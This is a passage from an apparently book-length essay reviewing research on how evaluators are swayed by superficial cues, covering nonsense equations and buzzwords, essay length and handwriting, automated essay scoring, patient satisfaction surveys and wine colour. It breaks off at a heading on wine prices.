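Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and thought that his new colleagues sometimes used equations mainly to impress. *The nonsense math effect* (2012) tested whether this works. Eriksson recruited 200 Americans online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each rated the quality of two published studies from their abstracts, one about food sharing in the Torres Strait and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners.

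Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither study involved sequential effects, and the equation's symbols did not stand for anything in the abstracts. The table shows how many points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the abstract with the equation than the one without.

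| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage of the equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The equation's benefit was clear only among people from the humanities, social science and "other" fields. There were too few medical graduates to tell whether it influenced them. People who had read more than 100 papers responded at least as strongly as those who had read between 10 and 100, so reading more research did not seem to weaken the effect.

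Training in mathematics may explain the difference between fields, but Eriksson did not test this, and people who choose science may differ in other ways. Weisberg's experts also resisted irrelevant material from their own field, which makes it more plausible that knowing a subject protects people against it.

Readers who could not follow the equation may have been sensible to give credit for it. Researchers who mention a model in an abstract have usually built one, so the mention is some evidence of extra work. But a dishonest author can easily add the same mention without doing the work, and a reader who doesn't know the mathematics cannot check.

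### Sentences made from random buzzwords

An explanation with irrelevant neuroscience still describes a real finding. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) removed the substance altogether, as the Dr. Fox researchers had tried to do. Its sentences came from two websites that combine impressive words at random in correct grammar. One uses words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a bestselling author on spirituality and health, and the other a list of New Age vocabulary. A typical sentence was "Imagination is inside exponential space time events".

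Participants rated how profound each sentence was, from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). A person's average rating was their receptivity score. Among 279 Canadian students who rated ten such sentences, the mean score was 2.6, and 27% scored above 3 ("fairly profound").

These scores may exaggerate how much meaning the students found. Only the lowest of the five options meant that a sentence was not profound, so someone who answered at random would average 3. Participants were also told that the sentences came from "relevant websites" and asked to think about what each might mean. Still, participants in a later study did not call everything profound. They gave plain statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" an average of 1.44, compared with 2.72 for the vague sentences.

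Students who were more receptive to the nonsense tended to do worse on the puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test (a correlation of −0.33) and on a vocabulary test (−0.37). A correlation of −0.33 means that, of two students picked at random, the one who did better on the puzzles would be less impressed by the nonsense about 61% of the time. Receptive students also tended to be more religious (0.27). In later studies with American adults, receptivity correlated with belief in the paranormal (0.30 to 0.35), alternative medicine (0.24) and conspiracy theories (0.17).

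Such correlations could arise because some people call anything profound, rather than because they can't recognise nonsense. To separate these explanations, Pennycook and colleagues added motivational quotations of a familiar kind, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain". People who rated the nonsense highly also tended to rate the quotations highly, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.43 in two studies, so a general tendency to be impressed explains part of the result.

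The researchers then measured how much higher each person rated the quotations than the nonsense. In one study, this gap was larger for people who reasoned better (a correlation of 0.23). In the next, with about twice as many participants, the correlation was only 0.10 and could have been due to chance, although it was 0.19 among people who did not already know of Chopra. This is weak evidence that reflective people are better at detecting nonsense, and not just harder to impress.

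These comparisons also assume that the quotations are more profound than the nonsense, which nobody had measured independently. On average, participants did rate the quotations higher, by 0.33 points in the first of these studies and 0.84 in the second.

Craig Dalton objected in a 2016 commentary that readers may find real meaning in a sentence even if a computer produced it at random, much as people reflect on puzzling religious sayings. Someone who rates a sentence highly may be reporting an insight of their own. Pennycook and colleagues replied that they define bullshit as something produced without concern for the truth, regardless of how readers interpret it. They agreed that readers can find it profound, but presented further evidence against the idea that more reflective people are more likely to do so.

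Both sides can be right because they are judging different things. A random sentence may prompt a deep thought in a reader, and a high score on the scale does not prove otherwise. But the reader would be wrong to credit the author with that thought, and employers, examiners and voters usually have to judge the author.

Shane Littrell has since applied the method to management jargon. In research published in 2026, he asked office workers to rate the business sense of computer-generated corporate statements mixed with real ones from company leaders. Workers who were more impressed by the generated statements did worse on tests of analytic thinking and workplace decisions, and they tended to see their own supervisors as more charismatic and visionary. These correlations do not show that jargon made anyone a worse decision-maker.

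### Long words and skill at making things up

Writing that is hard to understand does not always impress people. In 2006 Daniel Oppenheimer took personal statements from applications to graduate school and replaced many of the words with longer synonyms from a thesaurus. Readers were less willing to admit the applicants whose statements had longer words. The substitutions may also have made the writing clumsy, so he also simplified the wordy abstract of a dissertation. Readers who saw the simpler version thought its author was more intelligent.

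Oppenheimer's explanation is processing fluency, meaning that readers find the text hard to read and hold this against the author. Eriksson's equation may not have had this effect because it was a single sentence at the end of a readable abstract. Readers could skip it and still follow the study. They may also blame themselves for not understanding mathematics but blame the author for needlessly long words.

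Being good at plausible nonsense may be a sign of real ability. In two studies published in 2021, with 1,017 participants in total, Martin Turpin and colleagues asked people to explain a mix of real and invented concepts. Other participants rated how satisfying and accurate the explanations of the invented concepts seemed. People whose explanations were more convincing tended to score higher on measures of intelligence, and readers also judged them to be more intelligent.

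These readers were using a somewhat valid cue, since a fluent answer to an unfamiliar question can help an employer judge whether a candidate is clever. But the employer can't learn anything about an invented concept from that answer, and even if the concept were real, a clever candidate could make a false explanation sound right.

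## Essay scores and the length and look of the writing

People who score essays for large tests have to work quickly, so they may not notice when long words add nothing. In 2005 the SAT, an American college admission test, added a 25-minute essay. Its readers were told to read each essay once and spend two to three minutes on it, according to *Key to SAT writing test* (2005), a blog post that reprints part of a New York Times article.

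The readers scored holistically, giving one number for the overall quality of an essay instead of separate marks for argument, organisation and grammar. Two readers each gave a score from 1 to 6, and the student received the sum. If the two scores differed by more than one point, an expert reader decided.

### Agreement between readers

Testing companies use two readers because a single reader's score is unreliable, and they often cite agreement between readers as a sign of quality. But two readers who only counted lines would agree perfectly. Companies also tend to count scores within a point of each other as agreement. If nearly every essay deserved a 3 or a 4, readers who tossed a coin to choose between those scores would meet that standard almost every time.

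Powers, Burstein and colleagues, in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, show that readers can agree closely on essay scores that are only weakly related to the marks students get for their coursework. About 1,700 prospective graduate students each wrote two essays for the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. Two readers' scores for the same essay correlated at about 0.84, and 99% of the pairs were within a point. The students also submitted two papers from their undergraduate courses. The combined score from two readers correlated at 0.38 with the marks that trained essay readers gave those papers, and at only 0.16 with the grades the students' professors had given them. With a correlation of 0.16, if two students were compared, the one with the higher test score would have the better course grades about 55% of the time.

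Neither criterion is ideal. Professors in different subjects grade by different standards, which lowers the correlation, while essay readers with similar training may share the same tastes, which raises it. Still, the readers agreed with each other far better than their scores predicted students' other writing.

### Length and scores on the SAT essay

Les Perelman, who directed undergraduate writing at MIT, noticed at a conference that he could guess the scores of sample SAT essays from their length. *Brevity Is the Deathknell for a Good SAT Score* (2005) reports that he counted the words in all 54 samples made public by the College Board, which runs the SAT. Columbia Journalism Review quotes his claim that someone who graded by length alone would "be right over 90 percent of the time". The shortest essays, at about 100 words, got a 1, and the longest, at about 400, got a 6.

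The College Board's own researchers found a weaker link. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, analysed 2,820 essays from the first three sittings of the new test. The correlation between length and score was 0.62, and length explained 39% of the variance in scores, so the longer of two essays got the higher score about 71% of the time. One essay of only 220 words got 11 out of 12.

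Perelman's samples probably exaggerated the link because the College Board had chosen them to show what different scores looked like. If they were spread evenly from 1 to 6, their scores varied about twice as much as those of ordinary essays, most of which were near the middle. That wider spread would raise a correlation of 0.62 among ordinary essays to about 0.85 in the samples, even if readers treated length the same way in both. Range restriction in studies of job interviews has the opposite effect.

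### Why the correlation does not prove bias

Better writers may also write more in 25 minutes, and an essay needs some length to develop an argument. In the rating model, the correlation between score and length is b + aρ, where a is the weight on quality, b is the weight on length and ρ is the correlation between length and quality. Readers who give length very different weights can therefore produce the same correlation of 0.62, as these invented examples show.

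| Readers | Weight on quality (a) | Weight on length (b) | Length and quality (ρ) | Score and length | Validity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore length | 0.80 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Give length some weight | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Reward length that is unrelated to quality | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The College Board study contains one hint that readers responded to how long an essay looked. Essays that reached the second page averaged 7.4 points, compared with 5.3 for the rest. Most of that gap came from word count, but after adjusting for it, essays that reached the second page still scored 0.7 points higher. Large handwriting may have helped some students, though those students may also have differed in other ways, such as neatness.

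In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman compared tests with different time limits. Length explained 40–60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had three days. He blames the short test, which asks students to write on a subject they may never have thought about. But the pattern is also some evidence that readers weren't simply rewarding length, since they should then have done so whatever the time limit. Perhaps length is a useful cue only when time is short, because fluent writers then produce more. The tests differed in other respects too, and word limits on the longer assignments may have left little variation in length to reward.

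Kobrin and colleagues proposed a better test, in which readers would score essays with the same topic and examples but different lengths. Such essays are hard to write because an extra sentence that explains an example adds substance as well as words. The College Board stopped offering the SAT essay to most students after June 2021.

### The same essay in different handwriting

Researchers can easily change the look of an essay without changing its content. In 1927 a researcher named James had teachers score four average school compositions, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later the teachers scored them again with the handwriting reversed. The neat versions scored about nine points higher.

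In *It Is More Than Just the Message* (2011), Graham, Harris and Hebert combined later experiments of this kind from 17 papers. The table shows how much each change affected the score, in standard deviations.

| Change to the essay | Comparisons | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor handwriting, school students | 5 | −1.03 | −1.29 to −0.76 |
| Poor handwriting, college students | 4 | −0.39 | −0.75 to −0.04 |
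| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | −0.56 to −0.20 |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | −0.77 to −0.36 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 | −0.64 to −0.32 |

Spelling and grammar are part of writing well, so a reader who scores writing ability should take off points for errors. But in four of the five spelling experiments and three of the five grammar experiments, readers were supposed to judge only the content, and a history student who misspells "parliament" may still understand it well.

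The effects may be smaller in practice than they look. In many of the experiments on handwriting, spelling and grammar, all the readers scored versions of the same one or two papers. The standard deviation then measures how much readers disagree about a paper, which may be less than how much strong and weak students' papers differ. Most of these readers had no training in scoring. The researchers typically compared a clean paper with one that contained many errors, so the experiments don't show how many errors it takes to lower a score.

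Readers gave typed copies of essays lower scores than handwritten ones in all seven comparisons, even though typing makes an essay easier to read and most of these readers had been trained. Graham and colleagues describe an earlier study in which readers seemed to expect typed work to be more polished and to give handwritten essays the benefit of the doubt. Typed text also takes up less space, so it may look shorter. In 1994 another team double-spaced the typed essays and gave readers extra training, which reduced the gap but did not remove it.

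These results suggest that students who use AI tools to correct their spelling and grammar could earn higher marks for the same ideas. But once readers assume that everyone has such help, they may expect more of polished essays, as they seem to have done with typed ones. Polish will also be a weaker sign of the writer's ability, much as tailored proposals on Freelancer.com stopped predicting good work.

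### Programs that learn from readers' scores

Reading essays twice is expensive, so researchers have long tried to replace at least one of the readers with a computer. Ellis Page began this work at the University of Connecticut in the 1960s. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, he distinguished "trins", the intrinsic qualities that a reader cares about, from "proxes", the approximations of trins that a computer can measure. For example, apt word choice is a trin, and the proportion of uncommon words is a prox for it, since people with a good command of language tend to use more of them.

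Page's team had at least four teachers rate each of 272 school essays, then measured 30 "proxes", or measurable stand-ins for writing quality, in each essay. Average word length correlated at 0.51 with the teachers' ratings, the number of commas at 0.34 and the number of words at 0.32. A weighted sum of all 30 proxes correlated at 0.71 with the ratings. When Page's computer program and four teachers scored another 138 essays, the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and Page challenged readers to guess which of the five was the computer.

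The program largely ignored the order of an essay's sentences, so shuffling them would have made little difference to the score. Its scores could still match the teachers' because the proxes and the trins usually went together in essays by students who were trying to write well. Page had no measure of the trins apart from the teachers' ratings. If teachers gave long essays more credit than they deserved, the program would learn to do the same.

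In a separate study by Page, teachers rated 256 essays on five qualities, and the same 30 proxes predicted the ratings of creativity (0.71) about as well as those of style (0.73) or mechanics (0.69). Page took this as evidence that computers could handle creativity, but it could equally be a halo effect, in which teachers who liked an essay's vocabulary and punctuation also called it creative.

Later programs have the same weakness. ETS, which runs the GRE, built e-rater, a program trained on thousands of essays scored by people. According to Perelman, it measured the development of ideas by the average length of an essay's sections and based part of its vocabulary score on average word length. Two of its developers, whom he quotes, acknowledged that a program that only counted words could agree with human readers almost as well as those readers agreed with each other. They added that such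 a program would clearly not be valid.

### Essays written to mislead the program

ETS invited people to exploit these weaknesses in a study called *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001). The 27 writers, who included linguistics professors and specialists in writing tests, received a description of how the program worked and then wrote 63 essays. The researchers asked for some essays that would score higher than they deserved and others that would score lower. Two human readers, who did not know what each writer intended, also scored the essays for comparison.

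Writers who tried to get too high a score from the scoring program succeeded with 26 of 30 essays. The program scored eight of these at least two points above the human score on the six-point scale. The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Other essays combined relevant vocabulary and complex sentences with faulty logic. Writers who tried to get too low a score succeeded with only 10 of 24.

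In the GRE study of ordinary essays, e-rater came within a point of human readers 93% of the time. In this experiment, it did so only 65% of the time, while the human readers came within a point of each other 92% of the time. A program's agreement with readers on ordinary essays is therefore a poor guide to how it will score essays by people who know what it measures.

In 2014 Perelman and three students wrote a program, the BABEL generator, that turns one to three keywords into a nonsense essay. One essay began, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, reports that he submitted 38 such essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got the top score. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit of 1,000.

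### Ordinary test-takers and human readers

Nobody can run the BABEL generator during an exam, and ETS researchers have since made e-rater able to detect the essays it produces. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes how. ETS had already added a flag that sends essays with repeated paragraphs straight to human readers. Another ETS study found that replacing 5% of an essay's words with longer and rarer ones raised its score only modestly.

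Perelman replies that the flag solves a problem that doesn't exist, and that the real risk is coaches teaching students to pad their essays and memorise rare words. Ordinary test-takers' scores show some sign of this. On one type of GRE essay, e-rater scored people in mainland China about 0.6 standard deviations higher than human readers did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise long passages, which e-rater scored highly but human readers recognised as off the subject. But e-rater also misses many errors with "a" and "the", which are common among Chinese speakers, so coaching may not be the main cause.

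ETS's stronger defence is that human readers also score the essays. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE*, recommended using the program only as a check. If its score was within half a point of the human reader's, the human score stood. Otherwise a second person read the essay, and the final score was the average of the two human scores. But by 2020 ETS was averaging the program's score with the human one when the two closely agreed. Averaging can't raise a nonsense essay's score much, since a human reader would give it a low score and the disagreement would bring in a second reader.

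Human readers are less useful for catching padding, because they may reward it too. If the program learned to overvalue length from human scores, a padded essay could get a high score from both the program and the reader, and their agreement would prevent a second reading. ETS acknowledges that researchers know little about how readers reach their scores, and that this could undermine confidence in programs designed to copy their scoring.

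## Patient satisfaction compared with the quality of care

Few patients know enough medicine to tell whether a doctor chose the right treatment, whereas essay readers at least know how to write. But patients see much that medical records leave out, such as whether a nurse explained a new drug or came when called. American hospitals and doctors can gain or lose money based on how patients answer surveys about their care.

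### What the surveys ask and how they affect payment

The main American hospital survey is HCAHPS (Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems). It goes to a random sample of adult patients soon after they leave hospital. Most questions ask how often something happened, such as nurses listening carefully or the room being clean, with answers from "never" to "always". Patients also rate the hospital from 0 to 10 and say whether they would recommend it. Since January 2025 the survey has had 32 questions, including new ones about rest and the coordination of care.

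In other surveys, patients give their opinions more directly. Press Ganey's *Inpatient Solutions Starter 2025* (2024), a guide from a company that surveys patients for hospitals, includes a question on how well nurses explained the daily plan of care, with answers from "very poor" to "very good".

Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, holds back 2% of its basic payments to most hospitals for inpatient care and redistributes the money according to a performance score. The HCAHPS patient survey made up 30% of that score in the 2014 fiscal year (Hays, 2015, *Can patients be satisfied to death?*), and its share has since fallen to 25%. About 0.5% of these payments therefore depends on the survey. Some health plans also use satisfaction scores to set doctors' bonuses.

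### Higher satisfaction and higher mortality

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. Participants answered four questions about how well doctors and other staff communicated, and rated all their care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the five answers, divided people into four groups by satisfaction, and compared the groups' use of care in the following year. For 36,428 people, they also had death records covering an average of 3.9 years.

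The table compares the most satisfied group with the least satisfied one after adjusting for age, sex, race, income, education, place of residence, insurance, access to a regular source of care, smoking, chronic diseases, self-rated health and use of care in the first year.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any emergency department visit | −1.0 percentage points | −2.1 to 0.1 |
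| Any hospital admission | +1.0 percentage points | 0.2 to 1.9 |
| Total spending | +8.8% | 1.6% to 16.6% |
| Spending on prescription drugs | +9.1% | 2.3% to 16.4% |
| Risk of death | +26% | 5% to 53% |

Fenton and colleagues suggested that some doctors keep patients happy by granting requests for tests and treatments of little benefit, and that this extra care sometimes does harm. They had no direct evidence of this and urged caution in interpreting the results. The pattern across the groups also gives the idea little support, because only the most satisfied patients had a clearly higher risk of death than the least satisfied. The risk in the two middle groups was within 8% of that in the least satisfied group.

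### Whether illness explains the deaths

Very ill patients may get more attention from their doctors, be more satisfied as a result, and die sooner because of their illness. Fenton and colleagues had considered this and replied that the most satisfied patients reported better health than the others, and that their extra risk of death rose from 26% to 44% when the analysis left out the sickest patients.

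In *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the same data. They separated deaths that good medical care might have prevented from those it could not have, such as deaths from end-stage pancreatic cancer. Hays, a co-author, reports that good care might have prevented only 21% of the 1,287 deaths. The most satisfied patients had a 26% higher risk of dying from causes that care could not have prevented, which suggests that something besides their medical care was responsible.

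For preventable deaths, the extra risk was 23% and could have been due to chance. This is almost the same estimate, but it is based on only about 270 deaths, so the reanalysis does not rule out a link for preventable deaths. Splitting deaths this way is also an imperfect test of harm, since unnecessary treatment could hasten the death of someone with an incurable disease.

Xu and colleagues also found that more than half of the respondents were in a different satisfaction group a year later, although the study counted deaths for up to six years. People in the most satisfied group both times had no clear extra risk of death. Of the five survey questions, only the one about whether doctors spent enough time with the patient was significantly related to mortality. That would make sense if doctors spend longer with seriously ill patients, but with five questions, one such result could easily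 be due to chance.

Fenton's team then repeated the study with 92,952 people, 907 of whom died, in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). They found no link between satisfaction and death within two years when they adjusted only for social characteristics such as age, sex and income. After they also adjusted for health, the most satisfied group had 57% higher odds of dying than the least satisfied. Further adjusting for chronic diseases, smoking and use of care barely changed the figure, to 59%. They argued that if illness explained the link, adjusting for it should have weakened the link instead of creating it.

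This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the health measures came largely from the patients themselves. Cheerful people may rate both their doctors and their own health generously. If so, of two people who call their health "good", the one who is happier with the doctor may be sicker. Comparing people with the same self-rated health would then make satisfaction look dangerous even if it had no effect on their care.

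The link also appeared only in women, which the researchers had not predicted. They speculated that satisfied women may get more unnecessary care, but they did not measure whether care was necessary.

Studies that did look at unnecessary or intensive care offer little support for Fenton and colleagues' explanation. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* (2021) compared groups of patients with different primary care doctors and found that groups that got more care of little benefit did not rate their care meaningfully better. *End-of-life cohorts from the Dartmouth Institute* describes research from 2003 in which patients in the American regions with the most intensive care got 60% more care than patients in the least intensive regions, but did not live longer and were no more satisfied.

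### Comparing hospitals instead of patients

In 2013 Doyle, Lennox and Bell reviewed 55 studies of how patients' experience relates to the safety and effectiveness of their care. They counted 429 positive associations, 127 cases of no association, and few negative associations. The count doesn't reflect how strong the associations were, and many of them probably came from studies of communication. One meta-analysis in the review covered 127 such studies, and in 125 of them patients followed their treatment better when clinicians communicated well. Good communication is therefore partly substance in medicine, because a treatment seldom works if the patient doesn't take it.

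Evidence about safety is weaker. *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies. Seven found consistent positive associations, six found no association and 17 had mixed results. None found that patients had better experiences where care was less safe. King and colleagues, who work for a charity that runs patient surveys, rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and a link between accidents such as falls and low ratings may exist only because the accidents themselves make patients unhappy.

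Glickman and colleagues (2010) examined whether hospitals with more satisfied patients gave better care for heart attacks, using records of 6,467 patients at 25 American hospitals. Hospitals with more satisfied patients did better on 13 of 14 measures of recommended treatment. They also had lower death rates after adjustment for patients' risk and for how well the hospital followed treatment guidelines. A rise from the 75th to the 100th percentile in satisfaction was associated with 24% higher odds of survival, as was the same rise in following the guidelines. Satisfaction with nursing mattered most to patients' overall ratings, and good nurses may both please patients and notice when their condition gets worse.

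That estimate is imprecise because it covers only 25 hospitals, but other studies have broadly similar findings. Cardiovascular Business' *Patient satisfaction is associated with lower 30-day mortality rates* describes a study of older surgical patients at 180 hospitals. Hospitals with higher satisfaction had fewer deaths and minor complications, but not fewer major complications or readmissions. In research cited by *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, Medicare spent an average of $2,698 less on major operations at hospitals with high satisfaction than at those with low satisfaction.

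Satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of an individual hospital. Girotra, Cram and Popescu (2012) found that 69% of patients at the hospitals that best followed recommended heart attack treatment would recommend their hospital, compared with 59% at the worst. Yet grading hospitals by satisfaction and grading them by treatment gave results that agreed only slightly more often than chance, scoring below 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

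Satisfaction ratings could be useful for comparing hospitals even if one patient's rating is a poor measure of that patient's care. A single rating depends on the patient's health, expectations and temperament as well as on the care. Jerant and colleagues cite several studies of primary care in which patients' characteristics affected the scores more than clinicians' did. Averaging hundreds of ratings removes much of this variation if the hospitals treat similar patients. Fenton and colleagues compared individual people, so these differences could have affected their results much more.

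### Whether antibiotics earn better ratings

A doctor can give patients unnecessary treatment because they ask for it, much as a teacher can mark leniently. Coughs and colds are a good test of whether this raises ratings, because viruses cause most of them and antibiotics do not work against viruses. In 2018 Kathryn Martinez and colleagues studied 8,437 online visits by adults with such infections. NEJM Journal Watch reports that doctors prescribed an antibiotic in 66% of visits, another drug in 15% and nothing in 18%. Patients who got an antibiotic had more than three times the odds of giving the doctor five stars.

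CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes a similar study of 12,842 online visits for children. After adjustment, 93.4% of parents gave five stars when the child got an antibiotic, 88.9% when the child got another drug, such as a nasal spray, and 80.8% when the child got no medicine. The increase over no medicine was therefore almost two thirds as large with another drug as with an antibiotic.

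Doctors could also get high ratings while prescribing fewer antibiotics. Paediatricians' odds of prescribing them were less than half those of other doctors, but their odds of getting a five-star rating were 50% higher. When doctors did not prescribe an antibiotic, each extra minute of the visit increased the odds of five stars by about a third.

*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (2024) studied a service that was trying to limit antibiotics. More than 95% of visits got five stars, but patients who received antibiotics still gave higher ratings. An extra minute raised the odds of five stars by only 3%, so longer visits may have had an unusually large advantage in the children's study.

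None of these studies assigned antibiotics at random. Patients who seemed sicker may have been both more likely to get them and more grateful for help.

Face-to-face care may differ from online visits, where patients rarely know the doctor. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* studied people who saw a clinician for a cough in several countries. Overall, patients who got antibiotics were no more satisfied than those who did not. Only those who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied without them.

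The clinicians were much more likely to prescribe antibiotics when they thought patients wanted them. They correctly guessed whether a patient was satisfied 89% of the time, but this was barely better than chance because almost all the patients were satisfied. Doctors may therefore prescribe unnecessary drugs to please patients who would have been satisfied without them.

### The pain questions and opioid prescribing

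Patients filling out the HCAHPS survey used to report how often hospital staff had controlled their pain well and how often staff had done everything they could to help with it. Many doctors feared that these questions pushed hospitals to prescribe opioids, addictive painkillers behind a national epidemic of overdoses. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the government agency that runs the survey, stopped using the answers to set hospital payments starting in fiscal year 2018. The agency said it knew of no evidence that the questions affected prescribing, but wanted to remove any perceived pressure on doctors.

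In January 2018 CMS replaced the questions with new ones about how often staff talked with patients about their pain. It removed those too in October 2019, after Congress passed a law on the opioid crisis.

Studies found little evidence that prescribing more opioids would raise patients' satisfaction scores. In 2014 Schwartz and colleagues found that emergency patients who got opioids gave no higher scores than those who did not. In 2017 Lee and colleagues found no link between how much opioid medication Michigan hospitals prescribed after surgery and their scores on the HCAHPS pain questions.

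Doctors may still lose patients' goodwill when they refuse a request. Jerant and colleagues found in an earlier study that patients were less satisfied when clinicians denied their requests, including requests for pain medication. This might not show up in a hospital's average score, because only some patients ask for a particular drug.

Doctors may also have prescribed more opioids because they believed it would help their scores, even if it did not. To test this, researchers would need to compare prescribing by similar doctors who did and did not face pressure from the questions. There is some evidence of similar pressure in other kinds of care. Fenton and colleagues cite a study in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain, which usually gets better without them.

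Removing the questions also removed some information. King and colleagues describe a study in which hospitals' pain control scores were related to their rates of safety problems, while their scores for explaining medicines were not.

### What patients can judge

Patients are often the best source of information about whether staff listened, explained things clearly and treated them with respect. They can also say how long they waited and whether the room was clean. These things matter in themselves, even if they don't predict survival.

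Patients are less reliable judges of medical decisions. Fenton and colleagues cite a study of vulnerable older people whose satisfaction was unrelated to the technical quality of their care. Patients can often tell that something has gone wrong without knowing whether a medical error caused it. Doyle and colleagues describe two studies in which patients' reports of harmful events in hospital tended to match their medical records. In another study, reviewers found that only 2% of the errors reported by patients were real medical errors, and attributed most of the rest to misunderstandings or problems with behaviour or communication.

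King and colleagues suggest that specific questions may reveal more about safety than overall ratings do. They note that all six studies that found no association used only overall ratings. But five of the seven studies that found consistent associations also used only overall ratings, so this is weak evidence.

The study of low-value care suggests that patients notice delays more readily than unnecessary care. Patients who got the most unnecessary care gave their care about the same overall rating as those who got the least, but they reported late appointments more often and rated punctuality about 0.45 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers suggested that overstretched practices may order wasteful tests because these take less time and thought than better care.

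## Wine judged by price, label and colour

Researchers can compare patients' ratings with survival or treatment guidelines, but nobody has a similar measure of how good a wine is. Drinkers disagree widely about what they like, and so do critics. It is therefore hard to say whether expertise makes someone a better judge. Some narrower questions do have right answers, such as whether a wine is red or white, or whether two glasses came from the same bottle.

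### What the Bordeaux students did

The best-known experiment is by Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001), in *The Color of Odors*. They had noticed that professionals' tasting notes mostly compare a wine's smell to things of the same colour, such as lemon and honey for whites and raspberry and cherry for reds. To test whether colour guides the choice of words, they recruited 54 undergraduates studying winemaking at the University of Bordeaux.

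In the first session, each student tried a white wine and a red one, listed words for their smells, and said which wine had each smell more strongly. A week later, the students got their own lists back, in alphabetical order, with two more glasses. Both held the same white wine, but the researchers had dyed one red. The students mostly gave the dyed wine the words they had used for the red wine.

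Popular accounts often call these students experts. Gambero Rosso's *Visual cues can be deceptive* and HunterLab both describe a panel of 54 experts, and Gambero Rosso adds that the colour fooled even "the most refined experts". Nobody asked the students which colour the wine really was, or how good it was, yet other people cite the study as proof that experts can't tell red wine from white. In separate tests, Morrot and colleagues found that people who could not see a wine identified its colour by smell about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

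The method probably exaggerated the effect of colour. A student with "raspberry" on the list had to assign it to one of two glasses of the same wine. If both smelled equally of raspberry, or neither did, the red one was the obvious choice.

The dye may also have had a faint smell or taste. To check, 50 other people tried to pick the odd one out of three glasses of dyed and undyed wine without seeing the colour. They were right 120 times out of 300, where guessing would average 100. Morrot and colleagues concluded that the wines were indistinguishable, but guessing would produce a score that high only about 1% of the time. If people guessed whenever they noticed nothing, they noticed a difference in about 10% of trials, which seems too few to explain the students' choices.

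Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel (2022), in *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red*, asked people to rate how strong each smell was rather than choose between glasses. Dyeing a white wine red still made red-wine smells seem stronger. But people also noticed some of these smells in the white wine when black glasses hid its colour. Someone who smells cherry in a dyed white wine may therefore be noticing a smell that is really there, and Twistel and colleagues suggest that the red colour draws attention to it.

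### Experienced tasters

*The Nose Knows* (Parr, White and Heatherbell, 2003) tested 29 wine experts in New Zealand, including winemakers, judges and critics, and 23 ordinary wine drinkers. Each person chose two words for the smell of a white Chardonnay and two for the smell of a red Pinot Noir. They then rated how strongly various samples had each of the four smells. One sample was the Chardonnay dyed red, which they smelled in both clear and black glasses.

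Colour misled the experts to some extent. They gave their white-wine words higher ratings for the dyed Chardonnay when they couldn't see it than when they could. But even when they could see it was red, they rated their white-wine words above their red-wine words.

The ordinary drinkers rated the dyed wine about the same in both kinds of glass, but this doesn't show that they were less biased than the experts. They found the task so hard that they gave the two kinds of words similar ratings for the dyed wine even in black glasses, so seeing the colour could hardly make them less accurate. Parr and colleagues had predicted that the drinkers would be less biased, reasoning that people who know less about wine have fewer expectations to mislead them. The experts were more accurate overall, but expertise protected them less than it protected the neuroscientists who judged explanations padded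 with brain science.

Other studies suggest that colour influences experienced tasters. International Wine Challenge's *Fake rosé news* describes a 2019 study in which experienced tasters judged a white wine dyed pink to be more like a rosé than like the original white. In Nguyen and Durner's *Sensory Evaluation of Wine Aroma* (2024), which used no dye, experts rated 48 wines in black glasses and then in clear ones. Once they could see the colour, they generally gave red wines higher ratings for red and dark fruit and lower ones for citrus, and did the reverse for white wines. Colour is normally a valid cue to the type of wine, so seeing it may have made some of these ratings more accurate.

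### The same wine at different prices

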